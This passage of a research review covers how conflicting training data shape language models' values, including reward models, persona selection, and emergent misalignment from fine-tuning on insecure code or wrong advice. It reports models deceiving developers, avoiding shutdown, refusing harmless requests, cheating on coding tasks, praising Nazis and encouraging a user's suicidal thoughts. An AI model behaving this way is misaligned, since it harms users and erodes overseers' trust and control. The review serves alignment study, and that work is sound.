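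The theorem describes how the raters' votes add up, but in practice a reward model's scores also depend on the existing language model that developers usually build it from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of a reward model's preferences to that language model. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to agency, such as achievement, and those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion, such as affection.

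### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The criterion was supposed to be hidden context, but the reward model could infer it from the prompt. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while those in the helpfulness half were mostly ordinary requests. The model learned to score answers to each kind of prompt by the matching criterion, much as the model in the meat example learns to use a source cue.

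To remove this cue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and gave them two tests. The first measured how often a model scored a harmful answer above a safe one when the prompt was designed to get around safety training. The second measured how often it agreed with raters about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

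| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional, ten categories | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
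| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both criteria did worse on each than the model trained on that criterion alone. When two objectives compete, a harmful answer can still score high because it is more useful to the person asking.

The distributional models use the researchers' own method, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the other assigns probabilities to ten possible scores. Both detected the mixed criteria without data on which criterion each label followed. In the first version, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness labels and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness labels, but only 53% when it was trained on both. In the second, the figures were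 63%, 53% and 41%.

Detecting the disagreement did not by itself make the models safer, since both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its range of scores (the 1st percentile), which penalises answers that do badly under either criterion. This caution makes sense when one criterion is safety. On a question such as whether to eat meat, however, it would favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes, whatever their merits.

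In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the version that predicts a mean and a variance. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the size of either. The percentages above don't change either, because the doubling cancels out. But the means and standard deviations were also strongly correlated in their experiments, so the model had not clearly separated an answer's quality from disagreement about it.

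The proposed remedy is to add two rough labels to each answer, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. With labels from a DeepSeek model, a reward model trained this way was 80.4% accurate on one standard test, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. On a second test, the ordinary model was slightly better, at 59.3% compared with 58.2%. Some of the gain on the first test may come from the information about quality in DeepSeek's labels rather than from better modelling of disagreement between raters.

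### Which stage sets a model's stances

How reward models combine raters' votes matters less if both answers in a pair express the same values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when models' stances changed during post-training. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on comparisons between answers.

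At regular intervals during training, the models answered each of 550 questions five times. The questions covered 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. Bhatia and colleagues measured how much the probability of each stance changed during a training stage (drift magnitude) and what fraction of the stage passed before that probability came close to its highest or lowest point (drift time).

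Fine-tuning shifted stances early in training, toward those most common in the data. WildChat, one of the two datasets, consists of real conversations with chatbots, and 72.3% of its relevant examples were neutral. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Alpaca, the other dataset, consists of machine-written examples, of which 67% were supportive. Training on it raised the same model's probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and barely changed its probability of a neutral one.

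Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is slightly too strong because one method raised support for climate action by 0.27. They argue that the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style or length and rarely in values.

To test this explanation, they built a dataset in which one answer in each pair supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, hardly changed the model's stance in either case, probably because of its penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed more change.

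An interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a similar pattern in 2026. The team gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. These models closely resembled the released versions in how they handled moral dilemmas, how often they refused harmless requests and how often they cheated on programming tasks. The team warns that the finding may not hold for other model families.

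If these results are typical, most of a chat model's stances come from imitating example answers. Training on those answers uses log loss, as pretraining does, so conflicting examples should again produce a mixture of values or values that depend on context. A model that is neutral on immigration may be copying neutral examples rather than reflecting a compromise between raters who disagree.

### Training on both sides of a contradiction

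Some researchers now train a model to satisfy contradictory preferences, with a cue that shows which one applies. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios in which two preferences lead to different choices, such as whether to take or avoid a risk, or whether to compete or collaborate. Their method, Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning, shows the model each scenario twice, once with each preference named in the input, and combines the losses from both in every update. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy at picking the option that fits the named preference.

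| Training | Accuracy on side 1 | Accuracy on side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.3% | 63.5% |
| Side 1 only | 85.3% | 35.3% |
| Side 2 only | 33.7% | 85.6% |
| Both sides, ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1% | 74.2% |
| Both sides, paired fine-tuning | 88.3% | 81.8% |

A model trained on one side kept choosing that side even when the input named the other. Training on both sides mostly solved this, and one model came close to matching two specialists. Pairing raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 75.0% for a larger Qwen model, but only from 86.6% to 88.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a second set of questions, Llama scored 96.7% with or without pairing, so naming the preference and training on both sides was enough in that case.

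When a user's preference is unknown, the model can try to infer it from three of the user's earlier choices. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train a set of reward models without any information about individuals. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, about 70% of the reward models should score that answer higher. Each reward model can then be used to train a separate language model, so that the mix of language models preserves the raters' disagreement.

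Other researchers have used gradient surgery and related methods in preference training. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) applies one of these related methods, MGDA, to RLHF with several reward models. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) limits the parts of a preference gradient that conflict with the gradient for accuracy and completeness.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that takes the weighted average of the objectives' gradients and adjusts it to help whichever objective would gain least. The method caps the adjustment so that it doesn't favour an objective beyond the weight the developer chose. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the two objectives were quality and brevity, training on the plain weighted average generally improved the more heavily weighted one and worsened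 the other. The new method improved both. In a separate test of helpfulness and harmlessness, answers from models trained with it won between 43% and 79% of comparisons with rival methods, depending on the model and the weights.

In 60% of the summary pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so the quality and brevity objectives conflicted. The evaluation scores each objective between 0 and 1 on every pair, and on these pairs the two scores add up to 1. Any increase in the combined score must therefore come from the 40% of pairs where quality and brevity agree. The method can find improvements that a plain average misses, but when raters want opposite things from the same answer, it can only satisfy some at the expense of others.

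## Models trained on many authors and given one character

A chat model first learns to predict text by millions of authors who disagree with one another. Post-training then gives it a default character, the Assistant, which answers questions helpfully and turns down some requests. According to the simulator view, a network trained only on prediction has no values of its own and just infers who is writing and continues as that author would. According to the persona selection model, post-training selects one of the characters the network can imitate and refines it. If both are right, the network has no single set of values, but the Assistant might.

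### An encyclopedia by authors who contradict each other

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrated the first idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, and another third believed a different set, B. The rest believed both sets, including the statements that contradicted each other. Each article had one author, but nothing in it identified the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, then had it write new ones.

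Of the new articles, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both sets, which is close to the original thirds. The network's articles contradicted one another, as the originals did, but most matched the beliefs of one kind of author.

A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity halfway through an article. If A and B are equally large and have no statements in common, no method could do better, because one in sixteen authors who believe everything will happen to write five statements in a row from the same set. They will then look just like authors who believe only that set. Andreas could also make the network write as an A author 89% of the time by starting it from its average internal state on articles by A authors.

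In the meat example without a source cue, the model's separate answers often contradict each other. But within one answer, the first verdict becomes a source cue for the text that follows. After writing "forbidden", the model should then give B's reasons, and perhaps B's opinions about leather and zoos. A model that expresses a mixture of values across conversations can therefore appear firmly convinced within each one.

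Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to hold any belief as a whole, and that only the authors it models in a particular context have beliefs. Real models are less consistent than the toy network at modeling an author. One version of GPT-3 continued the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by describing a childhood in which the mother always made it.

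### The simulator and its characters

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by a writer known as janus, makes a similar distinction for language models in general. It calls the network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, and compares the network to the laws of physics and the characters to things that obey those laws. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the wrong answers to the student, even though the laws of physics governed every movement of the pen. A character can have goals, but the network would just as easily continue the text of someone with the opposite goals.

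The essay's main claim, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the limit of its own abilities. Log loss rewards accurate prediction of a cruel writer as much as of a kind one, so better prediction doesn't move the network towards either writer's goals.

janus also rejects the idea that the network is an actor who wants to play roles well. Such an actor would have reasons to make its text easier to predict and to avoid being switched off. But during pretraining the network only predicts text that already exists. Its own output never affects what it has to predict next, so training does not favour such aims.

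This last argument applies only to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the network generates the text and training rewards some results over others, so the network could learn to pursue the rewarded results. The essay also assumes that the network has learned only to predict, which low loss on the training data does not prove.

### Selecting the Assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the simulator view to chat models. The three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and credit the underlying idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and janus. They make two main claims:

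1. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data.
2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and users of a chat model mostly interact with that persona.

One way to predict the effect of a training example is to ask what sort of character would give the answer it contains. Training on that answer should then make the Assistant more like that character in other situations too. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.

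The strictest version of the idea treats fine-tuning as conditioning, or updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose that after pretraining, a model assigns a 70% probability to the Assistant being an A writer and 30% to its being a B writer. Post-training then supplies three answers on subjects unrelated to meat, each three times as likely to come from a B writer. By Bayes' rule, the odds change from 7:3 in favour of A to 81:7 in favour of B. The Assistant would now call eating meat "forbidden" 92% of the time.

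Conditioning a model on contradictory answers could produce an inconsistent character rather than a moderate one. In Andreas's encyclopedia, if a text contains one statement that A authors reject and another that B authors reject, neither type could have written it, which leaves only the author who believes everything.

A model can learn a character's behaviour from statements about the character as well as from examples. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no examples of this behaviour.

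### Contradictory training as inconsistent stage directions

Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which a model contradicts itself within one reply. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that the equation was correct. It then began its reply with "No", called the equation incorrect, then correct, and apologised for the confusion.

They compare the model to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. In their account, the model represents the Assistant as knowledgeable and helpful, but also as someone who answers "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because these look like trick questions. They say the model fails to write a believable character with both traits.

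If Marks and colleagues are right, conflicting training can produce both behaviours in the same reply, rather than a compromise or a separate context for each. This is their best guess, and a simpler explanation also fits. Training may have strengthened a habit of starting with "No", which the rest of the reply then corrected. Describing the Assistant in the prompt as someone who never expects trick questions could help tell the two explanations apart. This should weaken the "No" if it belongs to the character, but have less effect if it is only a habit.

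### What might lie behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. They describe a range of possibilities, of which three are the most distinct.

| Picture | Where the goals are | How far the Assistant's values predict behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Masked agent, or "shoggoth" | In the network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own purposes | Poorly in unusual situations, where the network could drop the act |
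| Router | In the personas, and to a small extent in a mechanism that chooses between them | Well while the Assistant is active, but not when the model will switch to another persona |
| Operating system | Only in the personas that the network simulates | Almost completely |

The router is the closest of these to context-conditioned values. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice, who knows the results and lies about them. Or it could simulate Alice for most questions and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither persona lies, but the system still misleads its users. Each persona can have consistent values even if the model's overall behaviour does not fit those values.

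### The coin-flip test

If the operating-system picture were strictly true, the Assistant's preferences should not affect what the model writes as anyone else. Marks and colleagues tested this with an unfinished user message that assigned one task to heads and another to tails, then stopped just before giving the result of the coin flip. In one version, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

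They repeated the test with every pairing of five preferred and five disliked tasks, running each pair twice so that each task was assigned to heads once. Across these 50 versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task. The pretrained model Anthropic made it from usually stayed near 50%. Post-training had therefore changed how the model predicted a coin flip in someone else's message.

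This result is consistent with each picture. On the masked-agent picture, the network itself has acquired the preferences. On the operating-system picture, the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. A third possibility is that the network has learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues conclude only that a post-trained model is not purely a predictor of text.

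The model may also have been avoiding harmful text rather than favouring a task. When given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no conversation around it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject. A coin-flip test with two harmless tasks, one preferred and one tedious, would help separate the two explanations.

Other behaviour outside conversations is evidence against a strong version of the masked agent view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that identifies a user's message. The model continued the request as if it were part of a computer file, much as a pretrained model might. They usually see no more sign of consistent goals in such text than in text from a pretrained model.

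### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant in the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role under five instructions. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over the answers that fitted the role. They then calculated the main directions in which these averages differed.

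The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers, analysts and consultants. The default Assistant was only 3% of the range away from the professional end, but it was much nearer the middle on the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues describe the Assistant as an amalgam of many character types. It most resembles the professional ones, so it is not simply an average of all the characters a model can play.

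Almost the same directions appeared in the pretrained version of Gemma, the only one of the three models with a public pretrained version. This supports the claim that post-training selects from characters the model already represents. But Lu and colleagues measured the pretrained model while it processed answers written by the post-trained model. The result shows that pretraining teaches a model to distinguish these characters, but it doesn't show that the Assistant's values exist before post-training.

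*Whether, Not Which* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports that simple classifiers can detect emotion in the internal activity of pretrained models as accurately as in that of chat models, and presents this as support for persona selection. But a network needs to represent emotions to predict the text of novels, whatever post-training does later.

Lu and colleagues also found that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. The models stayed in their usual range when asked for code or practical instructions, but moved away from it during emotional conversations or when asked about their own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama moved steadily away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged the user's thoughts of suicide. Keeping the model's activity within its normal range along this direction reduced such behaviour.

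A user can therefore change which values a model acts on without asking it to play a role. Even if the Assistant has consistent values, the model acts on them only while it stays in character.

### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

If a chat model builds its Assistant from characters in its data, the AI systems described in that data should influence the Assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most text about AI removed. For the other two, they added about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and science fiction, to ordinary data. AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

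They then prompted each model as an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of these, the artificial documents described AI systems in similar situations. The rest came from different source texts and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before post-training.

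| Pretraining data | Dilemmas with matching documents | Dilemmas without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on the documents about well-behaved AI also reduced misaligned choices in dilemmas that the documents did not cover, so the model had not just memorised the right choices. The effect persisted after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

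The documents about bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, which is hard to explain if a model simply matches the frequencies in its data. Each matching dilemma had nearly 2,800 such documents on average, but together they raised misaligned choices by only six points. Perhaps the words "AI assistant" already suggest someone helpful, so the model treats stories about good AI as more relevant, but Tice and colleagues did not test this.

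After post-training, the model trained with extra documents about bad behaviour chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to remove. However, misalignment lasted through post-training in some models that saw the documents only late in pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that bad portrayals produce worse assistants and good portrayals produce better ones, but only the effect of good portrayals was consistent.

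### One character from the start of pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) accept the persona selection model but warn that if post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, the result may be a patchwork with values that nobody intended. They define a persona by how consistently its values guide behaviour. Someone can be formal at work and casual with friends and still count as one persona, as long as the person and the situation together predict what they do.

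Their remedy is to put the intended character into the data from the beginning. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and harm. Another language model then wrote short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each reflection came after a special marker and commented on the preceding text based on the constitution. The reflections made up only 0.55% of the tokens. In terms of the meat example, the reflections added a new source with consistent norms and a perfect cue.

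Minder and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The pretraining data included reflections throughout for some models, only at the end for others, and not at all for the rest. All the models then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations rewritten in the intended character's voice. In one test, each scenario offered four actions, only one of which followed the constitution. Another test measured how often a model took a risky option, such as deception or seeking power, in dilemmas that the training had not targeted.

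| Measure | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the constitution, no reflections | 49.3% | 55.2% |
| Followed the constitution, reflections throughout | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| Reduction in risky choices from reflections throughout | 2.8 points | 18.2 points |

The two stages used different prompts, so the table's scores are comparable within a stage but not between stages. The difference in how well the models followed the constitution was not statistically significant before post-training, but it was large after identical post-training. The same post-training conversations therefore produced different Assistants, depending on which characters the network had already learned.

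Minder and colleagues also traced some of the Assistant's behaviour directly to pretraining by removing every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with reflections throughout still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without reflections never did.

The benefit also depended on how well the post-training conversations matched the character. When the researchers used the original answers instead of the rewritten ones, the large reduction in risky choices did not appear. Adding the marker from pretraining to the post-training conversations made little difference. The model seems to have recognised the character mainly by how the character wrote, rather than by the marker.

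Minder and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining. The rewritten conversations also improved the model trained without reflections on every main measure, and reflections at the end of pretraining were enough to make a model resist attempts to get around its safety training. In dilemmas about accepting human correction, the model trained without reflections made the fewest risky choices. In models with 1.7 billion weights, reflections reduced risky choices by only 2.2 points.

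The experiment also leaves the patchwork worry largely untested. A model that follows a constitution less often could still have equally coherent values, because it could consistently follow a different set. Testing the worry would require asking an ordinary Assistant and a model trained on one character the same moral questions in many settings, then comparing how consistent their answers are.

Tice and colleagues found that timing mattered much less. When documents about good behaviour appeared only in the last 1% of pretraining, their model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout. These documents described AI systems in dilemmas similar to the tests, whereas Minder and colleagues' reflections mostly commented on ordinary web pages. Late training may be enough to teach a model how an AI should act in a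 familiar kind of dilemma, but not to change how it handles unfamiliar ones. Neither group repeated its main training runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

### How much post-training adds

Post-training may also teach a model things that don't belong to any persona. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that less than 1% of the internal features it identified were specific to the post-trained model. Some of these features concern refusals and questions about the model's emotions, so they could have a disproportionate effect on its values. Marks and colleagues also warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make existing research overstate how much post-trained models reuse them.

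*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) gives stronger evidence against the idea that fine-tuning is only conditioning. It found that models trained with human feedback predicted text worse than the pretrained models they came from, even on the kinds of text they had been trained to imitate. Further training on prediction did not close the gap. A model that had only been conditioned to predict the Assistant's text should do badly on other writers, but not on the kinds of text it was trained to imitate.

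The objection becomes more serious as developers do more reinforcement learning. Networks with no pretraining have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any persona. Marks and colleagues reply that a network which can already simulate agents will find it easier to adapt that ability than to develop a new one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. They add that their account did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they did not measure this. They accept that it may become less accurate in future.

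*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* objects that even a good persona would not develop as a human does if the system became superintelligent, so its values would end up different from a human's. A commenter replies that the motives strengthened in post-training would mostly persist, and argues that if a persona turned against people after gaining power, its apparent goodness was never genuine. The reply assumes that a persona would still control the system's behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

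### Whether the view makes predictions that could fail

Persona selection can explain a wide range of behaviour after the fact. Marks and colleagues can attribute a chat model's humanlike behaviour to the Assistant persona, and they attribute inhuman mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to the network's limited ability to portray that persona. They also acknowledge that observations such as the coin flips provide little evidence for choosing between the masked agent, the router and the operating system.

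One of its riskier predictions is that a value should affect the Assistant more if the model learns it as part of a character than as a general statement. Minder and colleagues tested something close to this with their smaller models. Models trained on third-person reflections followed the constitution about as often as models given ordinary pretraining, while first-person reflections raised the rate from 26% to 37%. This fits the prediction, but even the better model was weak, since random guessing would score 25%.

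*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes two more direct tests. One intervenes on the internal representation of the persona in a case where the persona explanation and its rival predict different results. The other compares a trained model with a "told copy", the same model before training with the training examples in its prompt. The conditioning idea predicts that reading the examples will change the told copy in the same way that training changed the model. If it does not, training has added something that the examples alone did not convey.

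The second test would suit contradictory norms. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on conflicting answers about eating meat and put the same answers in another copy's prompt. If fine-tuning is conditioning, both copies should give similar answers to new moral questions and contradict themselves about equally often.

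## Small amounts of conflicting fine-tuning data

A finished chat model usually gives honest advice and refuses harmful requests. If a developer then fine-tunes it, accidentally or deliberately, on a few thousand examples that break these norms, the bad behaviour could stay in the situations the examples cover, spread to unrelated ones, or disappear with later training.

Experiments since 2025 have produced all three results. Training only on bad examples often makes a model behave worse in general. If the data also include good examples from other contexts, the model usually behaves well in those contexts and badly in contexts that resemble the bad examples.

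### From insecure code to unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which a narrow fault spreads to a model's general behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. About 20% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, and this rose to 65% when the questions contained reminders of the coding task. The misalignment had therefore spread beyond coding, but it was still strongest on questions that resembled the training data.

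The original study trained two control models, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code, but with the user explicitly requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that the requests mattered because an assistant that supplies flawed code to a teacher need not be malicious.

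The effect also occurs outside programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model, although a reward carries much less information than a written example.

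*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave in entirely different ways. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Misalignment also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict which answers would become misaligned.

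Some training examples also matter more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the bad examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers chose. The most influential examples differed between model families, so the effect depends on what a model has already learned as well as on the data.

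### A character from the pretraining data

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each respond to a certain kind of text. They compared GPT-4o before and after harmful training and picked out the 1,000 features, of 2.1 million, that seemed most relevant based on how much their activity had risen. They then strengthened or weakened these features to see which controlled misalignment.

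The most powerful feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine strongest features concerned sarcasm. The reasoning models sometimes described themselves as having another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

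Their explanation fits the persona selection model. Strengthening a bad character learned in pretraining makes insecure code or wrong advice more likely, which lowers the loss on the new data. But the same character also lies and breaks the law, so those behaviours become more likely too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A feature found in a misaligned model could still be a by-product of the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this possibility by extracting the relevant directions before any harmful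 fine-tuning.

Researchers can also start from a character trait instead of the damaged model. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to such a trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure can find one from just a written description of the trait. Developers can then measure how far each training example differs from the model's usual behaviour along that direction. This flags examples likely to change the model's character, including some that ordinary content filters miss.

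### Why a change spreads or stays in one context

Extending the meat example shows how the same training can produce both a general and a local change. Let the probability of bad behaviour be σ(b + w × c), where c is 1 when the model is writing code and 0 otherwise. The weight b affects every context, as a persona would, and w affects only code. This formula treats insecure code and a cruel answer as the same behaviour, which is roughly what the persona explanation assumes.

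Start with b = −5 and w = 0, so that the model behaves badly 0.7% of the time everywhere. Now train it on insecure code alone until it behaves badly in 90% of coding tasks. Because c is always 1 in these data, b and w receive the same gradient, and each rises by 3.6. In other contexts, the model now behaves badly 20% of the time. (The match with Betley and colleagues' figure is a coincidence, since it depends on the starting value.)

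Later training on harmless conversations, where c = 0, produces a gradient on b but none on w. It can return b to −5, but w stays at 3.6. Training on secure code would lower both.

| Training | Bad behaviour in coding | Bad behaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 90% | 20% |
| Insecure code, then harmless conversations | 20% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.7% | 0.7% |

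Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. About 120 examples of secure code cut the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar number of good health answers cut it to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health answers remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), 40 good examples were enough to sharply reduce misalignment caused by harmful training in a 14-billion-parameter model, and further bad examples brought the misalignment back. The paper concludes that both changes may be brittle and superficial. The quick recovery suggests that the harmful training did not erase the model's earlier norms. A few dozen examples could hardly teach a model honesty from scratch, so they probably restored a character it could already represent.

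### Varying the share of bad examples

In the toy model, harmless conversations mixed with the insecure code would push b down whenever it rose, but nothing would push w down. With enough training, the bad behaviour would depend almost entirely on the coding context. The result should therefore depend on the contexts the good examples come from as well as their number.

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers to the same kind of request, so the request did not predict which kind of answer would follow. Misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, even though the model still passed behavioural tests at that level.

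Dubiński and colleagues instead mixed insecure code with helpful conversations, which made the coding context a clear cue. They tested each model on ordinary questions, with and without an instruction to write the answer as Python text.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with the coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
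| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even 10% helpful conversations almost eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions. With the cue, which is only the format of the answer, GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code was nearly as misaligned as GPT-4o trained on 90%. GPT-4.1 trained on 20% was about three-quarters as misaligned as GPT-4.1 trained on 90%. Some misalignment remained with the cue even when only 5% of the data were insecure code. The models' values are context-conditioned, although the questions have nothing to do with code.

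The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. 20% of the recipes contained fish, and all of those also contained something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed three of the questions to mention the sea or seafood, between 1.4% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. One of these questions was about making money in the maritime industry, so the model had learned more than just adding poison to fish recipes.

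In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested whether a cue could confine bad behaviour when the training data contained no good examples. Saxena trained three open models only on bad medical advice. Every training request told the model to put its answer between two tags, and every training answer did so. The trained models gave misaligned answers 0–1% of the time without that instruction and 12–23% of the time with it. The higher rate was about the same as for models trained without the tags. Adding good medical advice to the training data made little difference.

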